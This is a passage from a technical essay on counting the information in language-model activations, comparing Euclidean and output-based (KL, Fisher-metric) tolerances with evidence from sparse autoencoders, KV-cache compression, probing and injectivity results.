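The codes also differ in accuracy. The autoencoder reproduces 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes count as lossless, and Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair. Rate–distortion theory gives a rough correction. If we allow the direct code to lose 7% of the variance too, it needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits per coordinate, or about 1,470 bits. Most of the apparent fourfold saving therefore comes from the difference in accuracy. The autoencoder's code could also be about 300 bits shorter, because it doesn't need to preserve the order in which the sender lists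 the 65 features.

This correction still measures accuracy by Euclidean distance. So did the paper's main experiment, which trained autoencoders on handwritten digits and compared description lengths at equal squared error. The missing 7% of a GPT-2 activation's variance could lie in directions that hardly affect the next token or in directions that determine it. To compare codes by output tolerance, we would run the later layers on each reconstruction, adjust each code until the average KL is 0.02 nats, and compare the lengths.

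An output tolerance would also change the best way to allocate the autoencoder's bits. The output's sensitivity to a feature with direction v is vᵀGv, and the strengths of features with low sensitivity could be rounded more coarsely. But reducing the average precision from 7 bits to 4 would save only 195 of the 1,405 bits, because 950 are used to identify which features are active. Leaving out a feature saves 21.6 bits, so most of the potential saving comes from omitting features that the later layers barely use.

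### Output-weighted codes for KV caches

*KV-COBRA* (Ha, Lee and Jeon, 2026) gives the most direct comparison, using the same compression method with two weightings. One weighted each key direction by the variance of the keys along it, which minimises Euclidean error. The other multiplied this variance by the mean square of the queries along the same direction, because an error orthogonal to every query doesn't change the attention scores. The product corresponds to λᵢLᵢ² in the formula for the best grid, with attention scores as the output.

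When they compressed only the keys, the two versions performed about equally at 2 bits per number and above. The table shows perplexity at lower rates, averaged over three text datasets.

| Storage for keys | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (uncompressed) | 7.67 | 13.15 | 9.50 |
| 1 bit, Euclidean weights | 24.76 | 27.18 | 12.97 |
| 1 bit, attention weights | 20.26 | 15.90 | 13.20 |
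| 0.5 bits, Euclidean weights | 31.17 | 36.50 | 16.33 |
| 0.5 bits, attention weights | 37.31 | 36.24 | 17.17 |

Each version had the lower perplexity in three of the six comparisons. The changes in output were also very large, and a quadratic formula may be inaccurate for changes of that size.

Compressing keys to 3 bits and values to 4 did much less damage. In Llama, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.13 nats per token with attention weights and 0.16 with Euclidean weights. In Mistral it rose by about 0.04 with either. In Qwen it rose more with attention weights, by 0.16 compared with 0.06. So the results don't establish a general advantage for output-based weights, at least when those weights reflect only the effect on attention scores and nothing later in the network.

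*RateQuant* (2026) uses the gradient of the model's final loss instead, which reflects all the later layers. It gives more bits to attention heads whose keys or values have larger squared gradients. At 3.5 bits per number, perplexity was 1.07 lower than when activation size determined the weights.

Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, report much larger gains at about 2 bits. They rotate the keys to align the axes with the directions that queries use most, and treat the values similarly. Qwen3-8B averaged 69.6 on five reasoning and coding benchmarks at 2.28 bits per number, compared with 70.8 with the uncompressed cache. With QuaRot, whose rotation doesn't depend on the queries, it averaged 10.1 at 2.25 bits.

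However, OSCAR also clips extreme values and keeps the first and most recent tokens in 16 bits, so the rotation may not be the only reason for its results. When Su and colleagues tested QuaRot on the same model and kept the latest 128 tokens in 16 bits, it lost only about 8 points out of 87 on long-context tasks. *WUSH-KV* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by using the same rounding method with every transform. Its own transform produced less error in the attention output than OSCAR's or a plain rotation in most layers of Qwen3-8B.

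Euclidean rounding fails most clearly along a null direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, some key coordinates in the first and last layers have a constant offset of several hundred. Adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores equally, so the softmax cancels the offset. But a rounding method that spreads its levels over the full range of values wastes most of them on the offset. *FlagRot* (2026) reports a KL of 4.7 for a 4-bit cache that rounds the keys without first subtracting the offset.

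### Where the quadratic cost misleads

*Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the quadratic formula on Ouro, a model that applies the same layers several times. The cached values accounted for 94% of the total sensitivity, measured by the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix, but the keys caused 89% of the KL when the cache was rounded to 4 bits. These shares can differ because the formula multiplies sensitivity by squared error, so the KL also depends on how large the rounding errors are.

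The formula was accurate for typical sequences but not for the total over all of them. On one sequence it predicted 11.5 times the measured KL. A single position, where the model gave its top token a probability of 0.9998, accounted for 93% of that prediction. An allocation that minimises the predicted total could therefore assign many bits to a few positions where the predicted damage does not occur. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) also reports a negative result from comparing a second-order rule for choosing which cache entries to keep with simpler first-order scores.

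Average output change can also fail to show what a code has removed. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compared 4-bit rounding in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of matching size. Perplexity was the same, but the noise lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, 3.1 times as much as the rounding did.

Another difficulty is that a model stores its cache before the later queries exist, so no single set of sensitivities is right for all of them. Bhandari, Gretta and colleagues (2026), in *Read What Matters*, store 8 bits per number and read only the bits that matter for each query. Reading 4 bits on average raised perplexity by at most 0.66% across six models, or less than 0.007 nats per token. This also did better than storing and reading only 4 bits. But the stored description still takes 8 bits per number, because different queries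 need different parts of it.

### An upper limit on the bits needed

A working code shows that its length is enough for the output change it produces, but a shorter code might exist. Su and colleagues' cache for Qwen3-8B uses 2.26 bits for each of 73,728 numbers, or about 167,000 bits per token. A receiver with a copy of the model could instead rebuild the cache exactly from the tokens, which take about 17 bits each. Engineers store the longer description because recomputing the cache is slow, but R(D) places no limit on the receiver's computation.

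For the same reason, one code's failure at a given length doesn't show that the length is too short for every code. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, plain rounding to 2.25 bits per number scored zero on all five benchmarks, while OSCAR nearly matched the original model with only 0.03 more bits per number. A lower limit on length has to hold for every possible code, and none of these experiments establishes one.

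## Stored information that an output-based count leaves out

An output tolerance is designed to leave out information that doesn't affect the chosen output. That information may still be in the activation, where the network could use it at a later token or to answer a different question, or an outside observer could read it. A Euclidean count with a small threshold includes this information.

### Available and used information

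Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information a model holds beyond what its answer gives. They showed images to three vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, and asked them to say in one word whether a certain object was present. Many of the images were artificial scenes of three to ten simple objects, so the researchers knew every object's shape, size, material and colour. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict these attributes from the residual stream.

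At the best layer, the probes predicted almost every attribute nearly perfectly, including attributes of objects that the question didn't mention. Only the position of the queried object was harder to predict. The scenes use three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, so describing one object can take log₂ 96 = 6.6 bits, while a yes or no answer holds at most 1 bit.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) names the two quantities. For a fact V about the input, the available information is the mutual information between V and the hidden state, and the used information is the mutual information between V and the model's choice of answer. The used information can't exceed the available information, because the answer depends on V only through the hidden state. If an object is equally likely to have any of eight colours and the answer is "yes" for all of them, up to 3 bits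 about the colour are available and none are used.

A probe gives a lower limit on the available information. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to mutual information, 95% accuracy on eight equally likely colours implies at least 2.57 bits. But as Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, a probe doesn't show that the model uses this information.

The output can also contain information beyond the answer. When Fedzechkina and colleagues gave probes more of the highest final logits, the probes could reliably predict attributes of the queried object that weren't mentioned in the question. A KL tolerance could still leave this information out, because a probe can detect changes in the logits of very unlikely tokens even when those changes hardly affect KL.

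### Different prompts, different activations

A theorem extends the argument from a few attributes to the entire prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different final-layer activations at the last token, which makes the map from prompts to these activations injective.

The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head in each block. All their components must be real-analytic, meaning that each one equals a power series near every point. Softmax and the common GELU activation qualify, but ReLU doesn't. Training must start from random weights whose distribution has a density, such as a normal distribution, and take finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

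In the proof, the squared distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as sin θ is zero only at isolated points. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts therefore rules out the first case, and an attention head that focuses on the first token where they differ can provide it. Random initial weights then have zero probability of giving the two prompts identical activations. Gradient steps almost never flatten a region of weight space with volume into one without, so training doesn't make the activations identical either. Since the number of prompts is finite, this holds for all pairs at once.

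Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in trained models by comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. They treated a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end.

A harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, and again found no collisions. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model, which fits Gemma's vocabulary, but ten prompts and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens can give at most about 126 billion.

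Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, tries candidate tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the activations at all positions of a layer. The theorem implies that the last activation alone identifies the prompt, but they leave recovering the prompt efficiently from that activation to future work.

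The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers. GPT-2 Small has about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² full-length prompts, but a vector of 768 16-bit numbers can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values. In 16-bit arithmetic, some prompts must therefore produce identical activation vectors, although a search of a few billion pairs could easily miss them.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits caused a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which still allows activations to differ by small amounts.) For the hardest pairs of prompts, the distance between activations per differing token also shrank as prompts became longer.

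Distinct activations can be hard to decode. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, reports that language-model embeddings typically contain relatively little information about the input, however much data and compute went into training. Networks trained to reproduce their input stored it almost perfectly. This finding and the theorem can both be true if many details of a prompt survive only as differences too small or too tangled for a decoder to use.

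Injectivity is also a poor measure of what a network has learned, because it holds before training. With random weights and exact arithmetic, GPT-2 Small would already have a different activation for every prompt.

### Separate at 10⁻⁶ and equivalent at 0.02 nats

Two prompts can count as distinct under the collision test and still be equivalent under the output tolerance. Suppose their final activations are 0.62 apart, like the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B, which is 620,000 times the collision threshold. Suppose also that G has eigenvalues 4 and 0.04, as in the earlier example. If the activations differ along the second direction, the KL divergence is ½ × 0.04 × 0.62² = 0.008 nats, so the prompts are equivalent at τ = 0.02. If the activations differ along the first direction, the KL divergence is 0.77 nats and the prompts are not equivalent.

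These results are compatible. The collision test shows that the vectors differ, but the difference is small in its effect on the next token, which is what the output tolerance measures. The outputs usually differ slightly too. Picozzi cites work that reconstructs much of a prompt from the next-token distribution alone, so an output-based count with a small enough τ would probably separate many of the same prompts.

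Before the final layer, two prompts can produce the same output without having equivalent activations, because the output also depends on each prompt's context. To test equivalence, we have to insert one prompt's activation into the other's context and see whether the output changes. Two prompts with different outputs could also have equivalent activations at the last position, if the difference comes from earlier positions.

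### When Euclidean distance is the right measure

Suppose someone obtains a model's activations from a leaked cache, with random errors of length less than ε/2. If no two of the possible activations lie within ε of each other, the one closest to the noisy copy is always correct. The packing number at ε is therefore the largest number of prompts that can be told apart with certainty from distance alone. SIPIT is similarly guaranteed to recover the whole prompt if the error at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens.

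Here the size of the noise determines ε, so the choice isn't arbitrary. The reparameterisation objection doesn't apply either, because doubling the activations while the noise stays the same does make prompts easier to tell apart. The observer also doesn't have to use the model's later layers. An output-based count at 0.02 nats would be the wrong measure of this kind of privacy risk and could be far too low.

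### How the count can change when the activation doesn't

Information that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one. Suppose two texts are identical except that one mentions locker 4 and the other locker 7. At the digit's position, the model predicts a full stop with equal confidence in both, so the two activations are equivalent for next-token prediction. Much later, both texts contain the words "the locker number is", and attention retrieves the digit from the earlier position. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits, the KL divergence between the two outputs is 3.9 nats.

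A direction that is null in one context can also affect the output in another. If a model processes an image before the question, the activations at the image's positions are the same whichever question follows. An object's material may have no effect on whether the model says the object is there, but it determines the answer to "Is it metal?"

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) define the behavioural null-space as the set of changes that leave the output exactly the same for every activation in a chosen set. This condition is stricter than being a null direction at one activation. They call a change dormant if it has no effect in some contexts but alters behaviour in others.

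A small network that sorts inputs into classes A, B and C illustrates this. Adding the average difference between the activations of classes A and B to an activation from class B makes the network output A, as intended, but only because A wins a tie with B. This output depends on a hidden unit that no natural input in the example switches on, and that unit also raises the score of class C. When a separate context value v exceeds 0.75, the output changes to C. With the same weights, natural activations switch to C only when v exceeds a threshold of at least 1.25.

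We turn the class scores into probabilities with a softmax and compare the altered activation with one of the natural class-A activations. The KL divergence is 0.016 nats when v is 0 and 0.027 nats when v is 1. At τ = 0.02, the two activations are therefore equivalent in the first context but not in the second.

Grant and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the example doesn't show how common dormant changes are in language models. It also depends on an activation that no natural input produces, so the problem matters most for volume-based counts, which include such activations, and for tests that insert activations from one text into another. Grant and colleagues found that three common interventions on activations move them away from their natural distribution. They recommend testing interventions in several contexts, since testing every context is infeasible.

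Fine-tuning only the layers after h can change the count. The activations at h stay the same, but the Jacobian of the downstream map changes, so a null direction can gain a positive eigenvalue. A probe is a simple version of this, because it replaces the later layers with a new classifier. Badger also trains decoders to use the vectors of a frozen encoder, so the decoders can learn to extract more from the same vectors.

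### Similar outputs from different models

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (NeurIPS 2025) that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their outputs, averaged over inputs, while no linear map comes close to turning one model's final-layer vectors into the other's. This result may seem to undermine the output tolerance.

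Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that are confident in the same answer but rank the alternatives differently. For example, suppose one model gives three tokens logits of 10, 5 and 0, and the other gives them 10, 0 and 5. The KL divergence is 0.033 nats. If we double the length of every unembedding vector, the logits become 20, 10 and 0 in the first model and 20, 0 and 10 in the second, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0005 nats. The final-layer vectors haven't changed, so they are as dissimilar as before. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial dissimilarity between some image classifiers that performed similarly well.

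The theorem concerns whether the whole set of vectors in one network is nearly a linear transformation of the set in another, where each network has its own unembedding matrix. An output tolerance compares two activations that pass through the same later layers, and it doesn't assume that equivalent activations are close together, so the theorem doesn't contradict it. But the theorem does mean that a Euclidean count measured in one model may not apply to another model with nearly the same outputs. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between output distributions, based on differences in log-probability, and prove that models whose outputs are close by this measure have similar representations.

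### Widening the output

An output-based count includes more of the stored information if it compares whole continuations instead of single tokens. The difference between the locker activations then depends on how much the digit affects later text. If one continuation in 100 contains a single request for the locker number, and the two texts otherwise lead to the same predictions, the expected KL is 0.039 nats, so the activations count as different at τ = 0.02. If only one in 1,000 contains the request, the expected KL is 0.004 nats, and the activations count as the same. A continuation-based count can still miss information that is rarely used, even if it is important when it is used.

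Another option is to combine G across contexts. Suppose activations fill a square with sides of length 2. Along the two sides, G has eigenvalues 4 and 0 in the first context, and 0 and 1 in the second. The earlier rule, which allows 0.02 nats in each direction separately, gives the following counts.

| Metric | Eigenvalues | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 4 and 0 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3.3 |
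| Second context | 0 and 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2.3 |
| Sum of the two | 4 and 1 | 10 × 5 = 50 | 5.6 |
| Average of the two | 2 and 0.5 | 7.1 × 3.5 = 25 | 4.6 |

Each context has a null direction, but the sum has none. In general, a direction is null under the sum only if it is null in every context, because no context can contribute a negative amount.

The sum limits the total KL over all the contexts, so the result depends on how many contexts we include. Listing the same context 100 times multiplies each eigenvalue by 100 and the number of states along each resolved direction by 10, although the network isn't using any new information. The average avoids this, but it gives little weight to rare uses. If only one context in n depends on the second direction, that direction's average eigenvalue is 1/n, and the rule stops resolving it once n exceeds 25.

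Picozzi used an average of this kind to make changes to activations that would work across prompts. The changes had to shift the model's behaviour on four prompts while disturbing its output on four others, called reference prompts, as little as possible. Picozzi averaged the metric over the reference prompts, then applied the changes to eight new prompts. The average shift in behaviour was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and target size. Measured by KL divergence, the changes disturbed continuations of the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than Euclidean changes did, and at least 2 times less than changes based on a metric from the first four prompts alone.

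This is evidence that an averaged metric can protect later tokens as well as the next one. But the continuations came from the same four prompts that supplied the metric, so the comparison doesn't show how well the average protects other contexts. Picozzi also computed each metric at a different prompt's activation, so the average is useful for choosing a shared change but doesn't describe the tolerance region around any one activation.

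If we can't say how often each use will occur, we can require the output to stay within τ on every task in a set. In the two-context example this gives 50 states, the same as the sum, because each direction matters in only one context. Listing a context twice no longer changes the count, and rare tasks have as much influence as common ones. Choosing the tasks is difficult, however. If they include every possible question about the prompt, any two prompts count as different, and the count is just the number of prompts. A researcher using this approach therefore has to specify the tasks as well as τ.

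### Euclidean reconstruction with an output check

A compromise is to compress activations by minimising Euclidean error and then test how much the compression changes the output. Research on sparse autoencoders often works this way. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the second step matters. It analyses 844 published autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. It examines how quickly the squared reconstruction error, divided by the squared length of the activation, falls as the number of available features increases.

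The rate differed between layers, and its best single predictor was the curvature of the surface on which activations lie. In the 9B model, one measure of curvature explained 93% of the variation between layers, and 87% when each layer was predicted from the others. Further tests trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and dimension could be varied independently. Dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained with the largest autoencoder.

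Zaher and colleagues derive the pullback Fisher metric and warn that minimising Euclidean error may not preserve the distances that matter for predictions. But they use the metric only as motivation and state that it is "not computed or used" in their experiments. Their results therefore show which layers are hard to reconstruct, but not whether the remaining error affects predictions.

We can check this without computing G by running the later layers on each reconstruction. If the stored information might matter over whole continuations or across several tasks, we run the check on those. The same procedure can set a Euclidean threshold, the largest ε at which no tested error of that length changes the output by more than 0.02 nats. Doubling all the activations and undoing the doubling in the later layers also doubles the chosen ε, so the count stays the same.

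Uneven scaling still changes the count, and the most sensitive direction determines ε for all the others. In the earlier square with eigenvalues of 4 and 0.04, the procedure gives ε = 0.1, which produces ten times as many balls as tolerance regions. Some of the extra distinctions may matter in another context, but we can't identify which ones by testing the current output.
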